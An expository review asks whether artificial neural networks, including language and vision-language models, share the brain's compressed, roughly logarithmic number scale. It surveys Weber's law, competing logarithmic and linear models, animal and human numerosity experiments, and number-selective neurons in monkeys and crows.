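# Do neural networks reproduce the logarithmic compression of number found in animals and humans?

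## Weber's law, compressed scales and what a network would have to share

People and many other animals can judge roughly how many things are in front of them without counting. The difficulty of telling two numbers apart depends on their ratio, so telling 10 dots from 12 is about as hard as telling 100 from 120. A common explanation is that the brain places numbers on an internal scale where consecutive numbers get closer together as they get larger. On such a scale, 1 and 2 are far apart while 101 and 102 are very close, as on a logarithmic axis. Researchers have reported similar spacing in artificial neural networks, including image-processing networks and language models. The significance of these reports depends on exactly what the networks share with the brain, and most of the terms for working that out come from psychology.

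### Numerosity and number symbols

Numerosity is the number of items in a set that someone sees or hears. *Symbols and quantities in parietal cortex* (Dehaene, 2007) distinguishes it from number symbols, such as the word "thirteen" or the digits 13, which stand for a quantity only by convention. The distinction matters for networks because a vision network receives an image of the items, while a language model mostly receives symbols.

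Adriano and Vande Velde (2026), in *Perceptual grouping, not covert attention, drives the connectedness effect in the ANS*, report a broad consensus that humans share with many animal species an *approximate number system*, which estimates the number of items in a set without counting. They add that researchers still dispute whether it works from separate items or from cues such as area and density. Castronovo and Göbel (2012), in *Impact of High Mathematics Education on the Number Sense*, contrast this system with an exact one that develops later, as children learn number words and digits.

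People can name the number of items in a set quickly and almost without error only when there are one to about four. Psychologists call this ability *subitizing*. Dehaene left open whether it comes from a separate mechanism for tracking a few objects or is simply the most precise end of the approximate system.

Above that range, three effects recur. In the *distance effect*, numbers far apart are easier to distinguish than close ones, so 5 against 10 is easier than 9 against 10. In the *size effect*, a fixed gap gets harder to notice as the numbers grow, so 25 against 26 is harder than 5 against 6. The *ratio effect* covers both, since performance drops as the ratio of the two numbers approaches one.

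### Weber's law

Under Weber's law, the smallest difference an observer can reliably notice, ΔS, is a fixed proportion of the quantity S: ΔS = w·S. The proportion w is the *Weber fraction*, and a smaller w means sharper discrimination. Researchers often define "reliably" as 75% correct answers when the observer chooses between two options.

Castronovo and Göbel put the average w of educated adults between 0.11 and 0.15. Other samples have higher averages. Participants in *On the functional independence of numerical acuity and visual working memory* averaged 0.20 when they compared dot arrays with a reference array, with averages of 0.22 for a reference of 16 dots and 0.19 for a reference of 32. Weber's law requires w to be the same at both sizes, and these figures are close but not equal.

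Weber's law has a counterpart for estimates, called *scalar variability*, in which the spread of a person's answers grows in proportion to the number shown. If someone's estimates for many arrays of 20 dots have a standard deviation of 3, their estimates for arrays of 40 should have a standard deviation of about 6. The standard deviation divided by the mean (the coefficient of variation) therefore stays constant, here at 0.15.

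Weber's law describes animal discrimination well only on average. The meta-analysis *How animals discriminate between stimulus magnitudes* found that animal studies taken together approximately agree with the law, but that individual studies show large departures in both directions. So departing somewhat from the law does not by itself make a network unlike an animal.

### Two models that predict the same choices

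Two models with different internal scales account for Weber's law. In both, a set of n items produces an internal value that varies between occasions according to a bell curve, and an observer comparing two sets picks the one with the larger value.

In the *logarithmic model*, the bell curve for n is centred at ln(n) and has the same standard deviation, w, for every number. Large numbers are hard to tell apart because their centres are close together. In the *linear model*, also called the scalar variability model, the curve for n is centred at n, so the centres are evenly spaced, but the standard deviation is w·n, so the curves for large numbers are wide and hard to tell apart.

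The chance of a correct comparison follows in a few lines. The observer errs when the smaller set happens to produce the larger internal value, so what counts is the difference between the two values. Under the logarithmic model this difference has mean ln(n₂/n₁), where n₂ is the larger number. Its standard deviation is √2·w, because two independent sources of noise add up. Write Φ(z) for the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. Then

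P(correct) = Φ( ln(n₂/n₁) / (√2·w) ).

Under the linear model the difference has mean n₂ − n₁ and standard deviation w·√(n₁² + n₂²), which gives

P(correct) = Φ( (n₂ − n₁) / (w·√(n₁² + n₂²)) ).

For a comparison of 10 and 12 with w = 0.2, the logarithmic formula gives Φ(0.182/0.283) = Φ(0.645), or 74.0% correct, and the linear formula gives Φ(2/3.124) = Φ(0.640), or 73.9%. Both formulas also give 74% for 100 and 120, because the logarithm of the ratio is unchanged and, in the linear formula, the gap and the noise both grow tenfold, so their ratio stays the same.

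| Pair (w = 0.2) | Logarithmic model | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 10 and 12 | 74.0% | 73.9% |
| 10 and 15 | 92.4% | 91.7% |
| 10 and 20 | 99.3% | 98.7% |

At this value of w, the two curves always differ by less than one percentage point. An experimenter would need about 6,000 trials on 10 against 15 just to reduce the sampling error of one percentage to half the gap in the table. In practice the models are even harder to tell apart, because the experimenter fits w separately under each one, and a slightly smaller w in the linear model removes most of the gap. Dehaene, who derives both formulas, calls their predictions virtually identical.

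Published Weber fractions should be compared with care, because w can be expressed in different units. *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures* (Dietrich, Huber and colleagues, 2016) uses base-2 logarithms in the logarithmic formula, which makes w about 1.44 times as large for the same performance. When an observer compares one noisy set with a fixed, well-learned reference, the √2 drops out of the formula, and the same w gives 82% correct on a ratio of 1.2.

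Other evidence might still decide between the models. *The Approximate Number System Acuity Redefined* argues that they make the same predictions only about accuracy, and that the linear model fails when it must also fit response times. Recordings from single neurons in monkeys also favour the logarithmic model. Randy Gallistel and Rochel Gelman defended the linear model by arguing that an animal able to add and subtract must have a linear scale, and Elizabeth Brannon and colleagues trained pigeons to subtract approximately. Dehaene replied that this argument confuses what a code represents with how it is written. A computer stores the sum of 1 + 1 as 10 in binary, but that doesn't mean it must report the answer as ten. He had also shown that a simple neural network could pass the pigeons' test with either scale. His reply seems right, and it applies to language models too, because logarithmic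 spacing inside a model would not by itself prevent exact addition.

### Converting internal noise into number

The two models are members of a much larger family, and a single conversion shows why. Let μ(n) be the internal value that a scale assigns to n, and σ(n) the standard deviation of the noise around it. Near n, one extra item moves the internal value by the local slope of the scale, μ′(n). An internal wobble of size σ(n) is therefore worth σ(n)/μ′(n) items:

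noise in number units = internal noise / local slope of the scale.

*A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli* (Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli, 2024) uses the inverse of this quantity to measure sensitivity. The conversion is approximate and holds when the scale is nearly straight across the width of the noise.

On a logarithmic scale the slope at n is 1/n, so constant internal noise w becomes about w·n in number units, which is scalar variability. (The approximation is good, since at w = 0.2 the exact coefficient of variation is 0.202 for every n.) On a linear scale the slope is 1, so the internal noise must itself grow as w·n to give the same result. If a network spaces numbers logarithmically, then, its internal scatter need not grow with n to match Weber's law. Scatter proportional to n on a logarithmic scale would mean noise proportional to n² in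 number units, which grows much faster than Weber's law predicts.

Power scales n^b lie between these cases. The *compression exponent* b is 1 for a linear scale and near 0 for a practically logarithmic one. Constant internal noise σ, converted to units of number, becomes (σ/b)·n^(1−b). On a square-root scale (b = 0.5), this converted noise doubles when the number quadruples. On a linear scale, it stays constant, so 100 and 102 would be as hard to tell apart as 10 and 12. If the internal noise instead grows in proportion to the internal value, with standard deviation g·n^b, the converted noise is (g/b)·n, and Weber's law holds for every b with Weber fraction g/b. For example, a Weber fraction of 0.2 could come from a linear scale with g = 0.2 or a square-root scale with g = 0.1. Aguilar, Maertens and Vincent (2026) use this relation in *Using simulation to disambiguate transducer and noise*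 to build simulated observers with very different scales but identical discrimination.

So discrimination data cannot determine the shape of a scale unless the noise is known independently. Zhou and colleagues propose inferring the shape from people's ratings of how intense a stimulus seems. Aguilar and colleagues object that ratings also depend on how people turn a sensation into a number, which may distort the scale further. They prefer to ask people which of two *differences* looks larger, because noise does not shift the average of that comparison. In their simulations, with 1,200 judgements per experiment, this method recovered logarithmic, compressive and linear scales under both kinds of noise. It went wrong mainly for strongly expansive scales with large, growing noise. The problem is easier in artificial networks, because researchers can inspect the internal values and measure spacing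 and scatter separately.

### The chance of naming a number exactly

Many tests of AI systems ask for an exact count. Weber noise predicts how often an observer who only estimates will hit it. Suppose estimates of n follow a bell curve with mean n and standard deviation w·n, and the observer reports the nearest whole number. The answer is right whenever the estimate falls between n − 0.5 and n + 0.5. *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability* integrates the bell curve over just this interval to model people judging how many marbles in a vase are red. The chance of the exact answer is

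P(exact) = 2Φ( 0.5/(w·n) ) − 1.

With w = 0.1, which is sharper than the adult averages above, the chance is 68% for 5 items, 38% for 10 and 20% for 20. For larger numbers it is close to 0.4/(w·n), so doubling the number of items about halves it. The logarithmic model also gives 38% for 10 items if the boundary between neighbouring answers is halfway between them on the log scale.

For four items the formula gives 79% accuracy, but people are nearly perfect. An observer would need w below 0.05 to name four correctly 99% of the time. Either subitizing has its own mechanism, or the approximate system is much more precise for small numbers than a single Weber fraction implies.

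The formula can also help distinguish counting from estimation in machines. A model's *exact-counting range* is the largest number of items up to which its exact answers stay at least 80% correct. An estimator's accuracy falls to 80% at n ≈ 0.5/(1.28w), or about 0.39/w, which is roughly four items at w = 0.1. A model with a range of 20 would need a w of about 0.02 if it were estimating, so some form of counting is the likelier explanation for a range that long.

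### Where to look inside a network

A language model works on *tokens*, the words or fragments into which software cuts its text. How numbers are cut varies by model. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) used 26 numbers, of which Llama-3-8B receives 25 as single tokens, while Mistral-7B receives all 26 digit by digit. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of *layers*, 32 in both of these models. Each layer adjusts the values in each list by adding to them, using information from earlier tokens. The list at one layer for one piece of input is a *hidden state*, which has 4,096 entries in both models. The model computes what comes next from the final layer's hidden state at the last token (*Causal Tongue-Tie*, 2026).

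A *probe* is a simple model, often a linear one, that researchers train to read a quantity out of hidden states. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the network uses it, a limit that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) stresses. Probes can also succeed too easily. Cacioli's used 4,096 entries to fit only 26 numbers, and it fitted them perfectly at every layer.

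A *vision-language model* takes images and text and answers in text. Typically, an image encoder turns patches of the picture into lists of numbers, a connecting module converts these into a form the language model can process, and the language model writes the answer. Researchers can probe any of these stages.

### Four things a network could share with brains

The simplest property is **spacing**, which means that internal values for large numbers lie closer together than those for small ones, ideally at positions proportional to the numbers' logarithms. Spacing alone does not predict mistakes, because a noiseless observer with a logarithmic scale would tell 100 from 101 every time.

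**Noise** is a separate question from spacing, since brain-like noise could exist without compressed spacing, as in the linear model. It is not obvious what should count as noise in a language model, because the same text produces the same hidden state each time, apart from small rounding effects, whereas a neuron's response varies. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026) measures how far the hidden state for a number scatters across five different sentences, and describes this as a proxy for noise.

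A network would also have to **use the scale** to produce its answers. It might contain a logarithmic scale that doesn't affect them, or compare numerals digit by digit without using a scale. Researchers can test this by changing the hidden state along the scale and checking whether the answer changes. When Cacioli did this in the layers with the clearest logarithmic spacing, the effect was little more than that of changes in random directions. In earlier layers, where the spacing was weaker, the effect was about four times that of random changes.

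The last is the **error pattern**. People answer almost perfectly up to four, and beyond that their mistakes depend on ratio and spread in proportion to the number. *Visual enumeration remains challenging for multimodal generative AI* tests for this pattern by correlating a model's answers with those of an ideal human observer, who makes no errors up to four and has w = 0.15 above that. A network can contain information about number without showing this pattern or even answering well. In *NumerosityVLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) could read numerosity from early layers of the image encoders in the vision-language models they probed, but accuracy across the seven models they tested ranged from 16% to 84%. A human error pattern would not show that a network uses a logarithmic scale either, because a linear scale with noise that grows with the number would produce practically the same mistakes.

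## How animals and people misjudge number

Educated adults rarely make mistakes when choosing the larger of two digits, but they take longer on some pairs than others. Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, used these delays to study how people decide. People might remember the answer for every pair, count the steps between the two digits, or compare the digits much as they compare the lengths of two lines. Participants chose faster when the digits were further apart. Counting would have taken longer for larger gaps, and simple recall doesn't explain why the gap would matter. Moyer and Landauer concluded that people turn each digit into an internal magnitude and compare the magnitudes.

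Dehaene (2001) argues that adults have no time to picture a ruler when they compare two digits, since the comparison typically takes 400 to 600 milliseconds. Monkeys, which have presumably never learned what a number line is, also show very similar distance and size effects, both with Arabic symbols and with sets of objects.

Still, people don't treat digits exactly like dots. In experiments that Dehaene describes, the same adults compared dot arrays or two-digit numerals with a standard of 25 or 55. Weber's law held for the dots but not for the numerals, and numerals in the same decade as the standard took an extra 70 to 100 milliseconds to read.

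### Estimating without counting

Rats show a similar imprecision with sounds. Meck and Church (1983), in *A Mode Control Model of Counting and Timing Processes*, trained ten rats to press a left lever after two bursts of noise lasting two seconds in all, and a right lever after eight bursts lasting eight seconds. Number and duration rose together in training, so the rats could have learned either one. The tests separated them. In some, every signal lasted four seconds and the number of bursts varied from two to eight, while in others every signal had four bursts and the duration varied. The rats responded to both. They treated about four bursts as the midpoint, with a Weber fraction of 0.24 for number and 0.22 for duration. (These fractions come from the points where rats chose "many" on 25% and 75% of trials, so they are not in the same units as the w in the formulas above.)

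Meck and Church proposed a single mechanism for judging both duration and number. An internal pacemaker emits pulses, a switch lets some through, and an accumulator adds them up. The total tracks duration if the switch lets pulses through for the whole signal, and number if it lets them through for a short fixed time at each burst. Methamphetamine shifted the choice curves for number and duration towards smaller values by the same amount, about 10%. A faster pacemaker would shift both curves in this way.

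Whalen, Gallistel and Gelman (1999), in *Nonverbal Counting in Humans*, adapted an animal task for adults. Participants saw an odd numeral between 7 and 25 and pressed a key as fast as they could, without counting, until they felt they had reached that number. The average and spread of the number of presses both grew in proportion to the target. The participants didn't seem to be timing themselves, because their reproductions of time intervals were much more variable than their key presses.

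They might have been counting silently, though. Cordes, Gelman and colleagues, in *Variability Signatures Distinguish Verbal from Nonverbal Counting*, made silent counting harder by having eight adults say "the" with every press. They also worked out that if a person counting n items has a small, independent chance of skipping or double-counting each one, the variances add up, so the standard deviation grows with √n. The coefficient of variation then falls as 1/√n and should halve between 8 and 32. On logarithmic axes, it would have a slope of −0.5 against number, whereas scalar variability predicts a slope of 0.

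The average slope was −0.06 when participants said "the" and −0.51 when they counted their presses aloud. So the way spread grows with number can help distinguish estimating from counting with occasional slips. Cordes and colleagues also found no break around four, where subitizing should end. But their participants produced a sequence of presses, and most evidence for subitizing comes from people looking at a few objects at once.

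### How precision changes with age

Infants need a large difference to tell two numbers apart. In *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants* (Xu and Spelke, 2000), babies saw arrays with the same number of dots until they lost interest. Those who had been shown 8 dots then looked longer at 16, and vice versa, but babies tested with 8 and 12 showed no such reaction. Justin Halberda and Lisa Feigenson (2008) measured Weber fractions in older children with a dot comparison task. The average was about 0.53 at age three, 0.38 at four, 0.23 at five and 0.18 at six. According to Castronovo and Göbel's review, the fraction falls steeply in infancy and then more slowly, towards the adult values of 0.11 to 0.15.

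The cause of the improvement is uncertain. Castronovo and Göbel point out that schooling cannot explain the gains infants make before they can talk, but experience with numbers may well contribute later.

### A logarithmic or a linear scale?

The rats' midpoint between 2 and 8 was 4.02, which could come from either a logarithmic or a linear scale, because the midpoint also depends on how rats compare numbers. Halfway between 2 and 8 is 4 on a logarithmic scale and 5 on a linear one. But 4 is twice 2 and half of 8, so a rat with a linear scale will also find 4 equally close to both if it compares numbers by ratio. Meck and Church fitted the data with a linear accumulator by assuming that rats compare totals this way.

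Brannon, Wusthoff and colleagues (2001) tried to distinguish between the scales in *Numerical Subtraction in the Pigeon* with a task that requires subtraction. Four pigeons pecked a middle key to produce T light flashes. Two side keys then lit up. One always required S more flashes before food arrived. The other, the "number-left" key, required I − T more, the number left from a larger total I. In the first condition S was 4 and I was 8, so a pigeon minimising its work should have switched to the number-left key once T passed 4.

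If pigeons had a logarithmic scale and subtracted positions on it directly, they would be indifferent between the keys when ln(I) − ln(T) = ln(S), or T = I/S. I was twice S in every condition, so the switching point should have stayed at 2. Instead, it rose when the experimenters raised S and I to 6 and 12, and fell when they lowered them to 3 and 6. For each bird, the switching point was close to a fixed proportion of S. Brannon and colleagues unpredictably varied the number of pecks needed per flash, which let them show that the birds' choices depended on the number of flashes and not the time spent pecking.

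The pigeons might have learned which key went with which number of flashes, without subtracting anything. Brannon and colleagues think this is unlikely because the switching point moved from 2.8 to about 3.6 on the first day of the new condition. That is a good argument, but a fully proportional shift would have moved the switching point to 4.2, so the birds may also have done some relearning.

Dehaene replies that a scale's spacing does not dictate the arithmetic an animal can do with it. The experiment therefore rules out only a logarithmic scale whose positions the pigeon subtracts directly. Subtracting positions directly would be a poor way to subtract numbers, because the difference between two logarithms gives a ratio. Dehaene suggests that the brain somehow undoes the compression before adding or subtracting. Brannon and colleagues allow that the brain may have a logarithmic scale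 elsewhere, but they find it odd that an animal would order numbers on one scale and subtract them on another.

In *The neural basis of the Weber–Fechner law* (2003), Dehaene doubted that behaviour alone could ever settle the dispute and turned to recordings from neurons.

### Placing numbers on a line

Other studies measure people's number scale directly by asking them to mark where numbers belong on a line. Robert Siegler and John Opfer (2003) gave this task to second, fourth and sixth graders and adults, using lines from 0 to 100 or 0 to 1,000. On the line to 1,000, second graders spread out the small numbers and squeezed the large ones together in a nearly logarithmic pattern, while sixth graders and adults spaced them evenly. The age at which children begin to space numbers evenly depends on the range. Castronovo and Göbel report that second and third graders are already accurate up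 to 100 while still compressing the line to 1,000, and that kindergarteners compress even the shorter line. For example, a kindergartener might put 10 near the middle of a line from 0 to 100.

All of these children had grown up around rulers and numerals. *Log or linear?* (Dehaene, Izard and colleagues, 2008) therefore tested 33 adults and children from the Mundurucu, an Indigenous people of the Amazon who have few number words and little access to schooling. A screen showed a line with one dot at the left end and ten dots at the right. Participants pointed to where sets of dots, sequences of tones, and number words in Mundurucu and Portuguese belonged on the line. They received two practice trials, both using the ends of the line, and no feedback.

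Mundurucu participants' placements followed a compressed curve, with 3 or 4 in the middle of the line. American adults spaced number words and sets of one to ten dots evenly, but their placements also curved for tones and for sets of 10 to 100 dots. Mundurucu participants with more schooling spaced Portuguese number words evenly but still compressed dots and Mundurucu number words. Dehaene and colleagues concluded that the initial human intuition of number is logarithmic and that the evenly spaced line is a cultural invention. The eight participants with no schooling also showed significant compression, but the group is too small to establish the exact shape of their curve.

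Critics questioned both parts of this conclusion. Jessica Cantlon and colleagues argued that a linear scale with noise that grows with number could also produce such placements. Dehaene, Pica and colleagues (2009), in *Response to Comment on "Log or Linear?"*, replied that this would require additional and doubtful assumptions, and noted that participants spaced Portuguese number words evenly but compressed dots. The ratio rule proposed for rats seems to be a simple candidate for the missing assumption. Under that rule, the midpoint between 1 and 10 is √10, or about 3.2, which is roughly where the Mundurucu put the middle. Rafael Núñez doubted that the Mundurucu have an intuition of a number line. Izard, Dehaene and colleagues, in *Response to Nuñez*, agreed that the Mundurucu have not mastered the formal properties of number lines or logarithms, and claimed only that a logarithmic placement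 feels right to them.

Hilary Barth and Annie Paladino (2011) explained children's curves as *proportion judgements*. To place 10 on a line that ends at 100, a child has to judge how large 10 is relative to the whole. If the child perceives both the part (10) and the remainder (90) on a power scale with compression exponent b, the placement of n on a line from 0 to N is

position = n^b / ( n^b + (N − n)^b ).

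With b = 0.6, this puts 10 at 21, 50 at 50 and 90 at 79, giving an S-shaped curve that straightens as b approaches 1. A child who ignores the upper end and judges only the size of n would produce a plain power curve, and b = 0.3 would put 10 in the middle of the line. The proportion account therefore keeps some compression without requiring a sudden switch from a logarithmic to a linear scale during childhood. The S-shaped version cannot explain the Mundurucu curve, because it always puts the middle number at the middle of the line.

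Guido Marco Cicchini and colleagues (2014) proposed that people's answers can look logarithmic without a fixed compressed scale. When adults placed sets of dots on a line, their answers drifted towards the number they had seen on the previous trial. This is a sensible strategy when perception is uncertain and the world is stable, and the previous number should have more influence when the current one is harder to perceive. Under Weber's law, people perceive large numbers less precisely, so answers for large numbers should drift further. Suppose the previous set had 50 dots. If an answer of 10 moves 5% of the way towards 50, it lands on 12, but if an answer of 90 moves 30% of the way, it lands on 78. Over many trials, the average answers for large numbers fall more than those for small numbers rise, so the curve looks logarithmic.

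This account fits the American results well, since participants' placements curved only for tones and large sets of dots, which they could not count. It might also explain why educated Mundurucu spaced Portuguese number words evenly, if they knew those words more exactly than the ones in their own language. A curved number line is therefore weak evidence for a logarithmic scale, whether it comes from a child or a machine. Experimenters would at least need to check whether answers depend on the previous item.

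### When the spread is not proportional to the number

Scalar variability, a constant coefficient of variation, is also open to question. Researchers have often treated it as the signature of an innate number sense, because the same pattern in rats, infants and adults suggests a mechanism that all of them inherited. Testolin and McClelland (2020), in *Do estimates of numerosity really adhere to Weber's law?*, reanalysed two data sets that others had cited as standard examples.

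In a study by Susannah Revkin and colleagues, adults saw between 10 and 80 dots and answered with a multiple of ten. The coefficient of variation was 0.18 for 10 dots, rose to 0.28 for 30 and fell to 0.11 for 80. Revkin and colleagues attributed this to the limits of the answer range, because someone who sees 80 dots can only err downwards. Testolin and McClelland simulated observers with these limits and a constant underlying coefficient of variation, and found that the limits alone did not explain the pattern. In the only models that fitted acceptably, people switch to judging density when displays become crowded, which makes the spread grow with √n.

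Density may not have increased with number in all of Revkin's displays, so Testolin and McClelland also examined a 1974 experiment by C. V. Newman in which it did. There too, the coefficient of variation fell as the number of dots grew, and the spread grew roughly as n^0.85. Testolin and McClelland could not rule out that Weber's law holds for sparse displays and that people rely on density in denser ones.

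The other standard data set came from two rats that John Platt and David Johnson had rewarded for pressing one lever at least 4, 8, 16 or 24 times before moving to a second lever. Gallistel and Gelman had presented one rat's results as a textbook example of a constant coefficient. Testolin and McClelland found instead that the spread grew approximately with the square root of the number of presses, with exponents of about 0.5 for both rats. Their fitted curve for the rat in Gallistel and Gelman's example implies that the coefficient falls from about 0.33 at a target of 4 to 0.16 at 24. Independent noise on each press would produce this pattern. Cordes and colleagues found the same pattern in people counting aloud, but since rats show it too, square-root growth does not by itself show that anyone is counting with words.

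Testolin and McClelland had to read many of their values off published graphs, and two rats are a small sample. They conclude only that some experiments show a constant coefficient, including one with 8 to about 80 dots, and others do not. A thesis on pigeons and humans, *The Discrimination and Representation of Relative and Absolute Number*, also reports responses that departed from scalar variability. If the pattern changes with the task, it cannot be used to identify a single inherited mechanism. Testolin and McClelland suggest that people and animals combine several mechanisms to suit the task, and that the feedback in many experiments helps them calibrate. An innate number sense could still exist, but approximate agreement with Weber's law isn't good evidence for it, especially since artificial networks can develop the same agreement through learning.

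### Size, density and spacing

According to Adriano and Vande Velde, researchers have found that people's judgements of number are also biased by the size of the items, their total area, their density and the area they spread over. No experimenter can remove all these cues at once, because two sets with different numbers of items must also differ in something else. If the dots are all the same size, for example, the set with more dots has a greater total dot area. In one theory, each item is surrounded by a small region, and people judge number from the total area of these regions. When items are close together, their regions overlap, so people underestimate how many there are.

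People also give lower estimates when lines join some of the dots, presumably because they see each joined pair as one object. Adriano and Vande Velde found this when they showed 19 adults arrays of 14 to 20 dots for a quarter of a second. Each array contained two red lines, which either joined pairs of dots or ended near them without touching. The lines did not change how quickly participants spotted a target elsewhere in the display, so a shift of attention is an unlikely explanation. The lower estimates suggest that people divide the scene into objects before estimating their number, and don't just measure the amount of ink.

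The same experiment found no significant change in the coefficient of variation between 14 and 20 dots. This is weak evidence for scalar variability, because the coefficient would fall by only 16% over this range even if the standard deviation grew with the square root of the number of dots. The analysis also discarded estimates outside limits that grew in proportion to the number of dots.

In very dense displays, with around 100 items, observers can no longer pick out individual items. The Weber fraction then falls as the number grows, instead of staying constant as Weber's law predicts, so people do relatively better than the law implies.

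Young children can nevertheless respond to number. Lourenco, Aulet and colleagues (2017) report that children aged three and a half chose the more numerous array more often than chance, even when it had smaller items and less total area. Animal studies need similar checks. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* (Lorenzi, Perrino and Vallortigara, 2021) describes an experiment in which bees appeared to learn number under a conventional training procedure, but further tests showed that they were using continuous cues. A vision network trained on pictures in which more objects always cover more pixels might likewise only appear to judge number.

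### What schooling changes

Schooling has a clear effect on how people use number symbols and a much smaller effect on how precisely they see quantity. Castronovo and Göbel compared university mathematics students with a control group. The mathematics students' Weber fractions for dots were not significantly better, but participants with higher mathematics achievement compared numerals better and matched them to quantities more accurately. French participants were slightly more precise than the Mundurucu, with an average Weber fraction of 0.12 compared with 0.17, but schooling is only one of many differences between these groups.

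People first space numbers evenly on a number line for familiar ranges and for symbols whose values they know exactly. Dehaene and colleagues suggest that experience with measurement, addition and subtraction may cause the shift to even spacing, because it teaches people that consecutive numbers are always one unit apart. Knowing how to count is not enough to produce this shift, since most of the Mundurucu participants could count but still compressed the line.

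### The error pattern to match

People and rats often depart from Weber's law, so a better measure for a network is the exponent p in a rule where the spread of estimates grows as n^p. The table shows how p affects the calculated score on 40 against 48 for an observer who gets 74% correct on 10 against 12, which has the same ratio.

| Spread grows as | Where researchers found a similar exponent | Score on 40 against 48 |
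|---|---|---|
| n | Adults pressing a key while saying "the" | 74% |
| n^0.75 | Two adults judging 10 to 400 dots | 82% |
| n^0.5 | Two rats pressing a lever; adults counting aloud | 90% |

The middle row comes from a 1983 study by Arthur Burgess and Horace Barlow, whose participants had exponents of 0.75 and 0.71. A network that scored 82% when comparing 40 with 48 would still resemble a person, even though it would break Weber's law. A network that scored 74% on 10 against 12 and 55% on 40 against 48 would not resemble a person, because its precision would fall faster than the numbers grow.

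With pictures, a human-like network should also be almost perfect at reporting how many objects there are when there are four or fewer, give lower estimates when lines join the objects, and change its estimates with the objects' size and density. With numerals, it should make almost no mistakes on small numbers, since people's difficulty with digits close in value appears mainly in their response times. A network that performs the same amount of computation for every answer doesn't slow down on harder comparisons, so researchers must instead measure how strongly it favours the right answer over the wrong one.

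## Number-selective neurons

The choices animals and people make are consistent with either a logarithmic or a linear scale, so researchers have looked for the scale in the firing of single neurons. Some neurons fire most for a particular number of items and progressively less for numbers further away. Others fire steadily more, or steadily less, as the number grows.

### Finding a tuned neuron

Nieder and Miller (2003), in *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude*, recorded from neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, while two rhesus monkeys performed a *delayed matching task*. On each trial, a monkey saw a sample of dots for 0.8 seconds, remembered it through a one-second delay, and then saw a test display. The monkey had to release a lever if the test display had the same number of dots as the sample, and otherwise keep holding it until a matching display appeared.

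A monkey could also solve this task by matching the total area or density of the dots. Nieder and Miller therefore varied the dots' sizes and positions at random, drew 100 new images of each number for every session, and never used the same image as both sample and test. In control displays they equalised the total area, changed the density, arranged the dots in lines or polygons, or replaced them with other shapes. The monkeys still succeeded on these displays, which suggests they were not relying on any one of these cues.

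Nieder and Miller used an analysis of variance to find the neurons that responded to number. This tests whether a neuron's average firing differs between numbers by more than its trial-to-trial variation would explain. Of 352 neurons, 131 passed while the sample was visible and 111 passed during the delay. Chance alone would produce three or four in each period. The number that made a neuron fire most was its *preferred number*. Nieder and Miller rescaled each neuron's firing to run from 0% to 100% and averaged the neurons that shared a preferred number. Plotting this average against the number of dots gives a *tuning curve*.

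### The same curves on four axes

The tuning curves were lopsided on a linear axis, falling more slowly towards larger numbers. Nieder and Miller replotted them on three compressed axes and fitted a bell curve each time. Because a bell curve is symmetric, it fits best on the axis where the data are most symmetric. They also fitted bell curves to the monkeys' choices on each axis, using the percentage of trials on which a monkey treated each test number as a match. The table shows r², the share of the variation that the bell curves explain.

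| Axis | Choices (samples of 2 to 6) | Neurons, sample visible (1 to 5) | Neurons, delay (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| n^0.5 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| n^0.33 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Logarithmic | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

If a neuron prefers 2 and fires half as strongly for 1, the axis on which its curve is symmetric determines where above 2 its firing should also drop to half. This should happen at 3 for a linear axis and at 4 for a logarithmic one, because 4 is twice 2 just as 2 is twice 1. For square-root and cube-root axes, it should happen at about 3.3 and 3.5.

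The curves also widened as the preferred number increased when plotted on a linear axis, but their width stayed practically constant on a logarithmic one. A single bell curve, shifted along the logarithmic axis, can describe all the neurons, whereas a linear axis needs a different, lopsided curve for each number. Dehaene therefore considers the logarithmic description simpler. He adds that the monkeys' training did not impose a logarithmic code, because they saw the numbers 1 to 5 about equally often, and an exact, evenly spaced code would have served them best.

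Constant width on a logarithmic axis is weak evidence of compression by itself, because a linear scale with noise proportional to number also gives curves of nearly constant width. The case for compression therefore depends on whether the curves are symmetric on that axis. Even symmetry is weak evidence when the curves come from choices, because the linear model's formula for comparing two sets makes 2 against 4 exactly as hard as 4 against 8. A monkey with a linear scale could also produce symmetric choices on a logarithmic axis.

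Neurons provide a more direct test, but noise could distort their tuning curves too. Suppose the scale is linear and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 times the number shown (w = 0.3), and that this noise arises before the signal reaches a neuron tuned to 4. The noise would have to reach 3.3 standard deviations to make two dots look like four, but only 1.1 to make six dots look like four. On average, the neuron would therefore respond more to six dots than to two, making its curve lopsided even without compression. The recordings favour a compressed scale but don't strictly rule out a linear one.

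The range of only one to five dots was another weakness, because a neuron that prefers 1 or 5 shows just one side of its curve. Dehaene pointed out that the logarithmic axis had only a small advantage over the power axes, and that a wider range might separate them. Nieder and Merten's *A Labeled-Line Code for Small and Large Numerosities in the Monkey* extended the range to 30 dots, with 519 neurons from two monkeys. About 29% of the neurons were selective for number while the sample was visible. Their preferred numbers covered the whole range, although more neurons preferred 1 than any other number.

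The three compressed axes again fitted the neurons better than the linear one, but did not differ significantly from each other. The widths were practically constant on both the logarithmic and the cube-root axis. Internal noise that is constant on a cube-root scale grows as about n^0.67 in number units, more slowly than Weber's law requires. The neurons' tuning is therefore compressed, but the exact form of the compression remains uncertain.

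### Crows

Birds have similar neurons. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* (Nieder, 2020) reviews experiments in which carrion crows performed the same matching task. Neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale, a region researchers compare to the primate prefrontal cortex, also had tuning curves that were most symmetric on a logarithmic axis.

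However, brains that share the form of a number code can differ in its precision. The crows were much less precise than monkeys and people, with an average Weber fraction of 1.42 for 4 to 30 dots, compared with 0.55 for both other groups. (These fractions use a different threshold from the w in the formulas above.) Part of the gap may be because the wrong answers in the crows' version of the task were easier to rule out, so the crows did not have to discriminate as finely.

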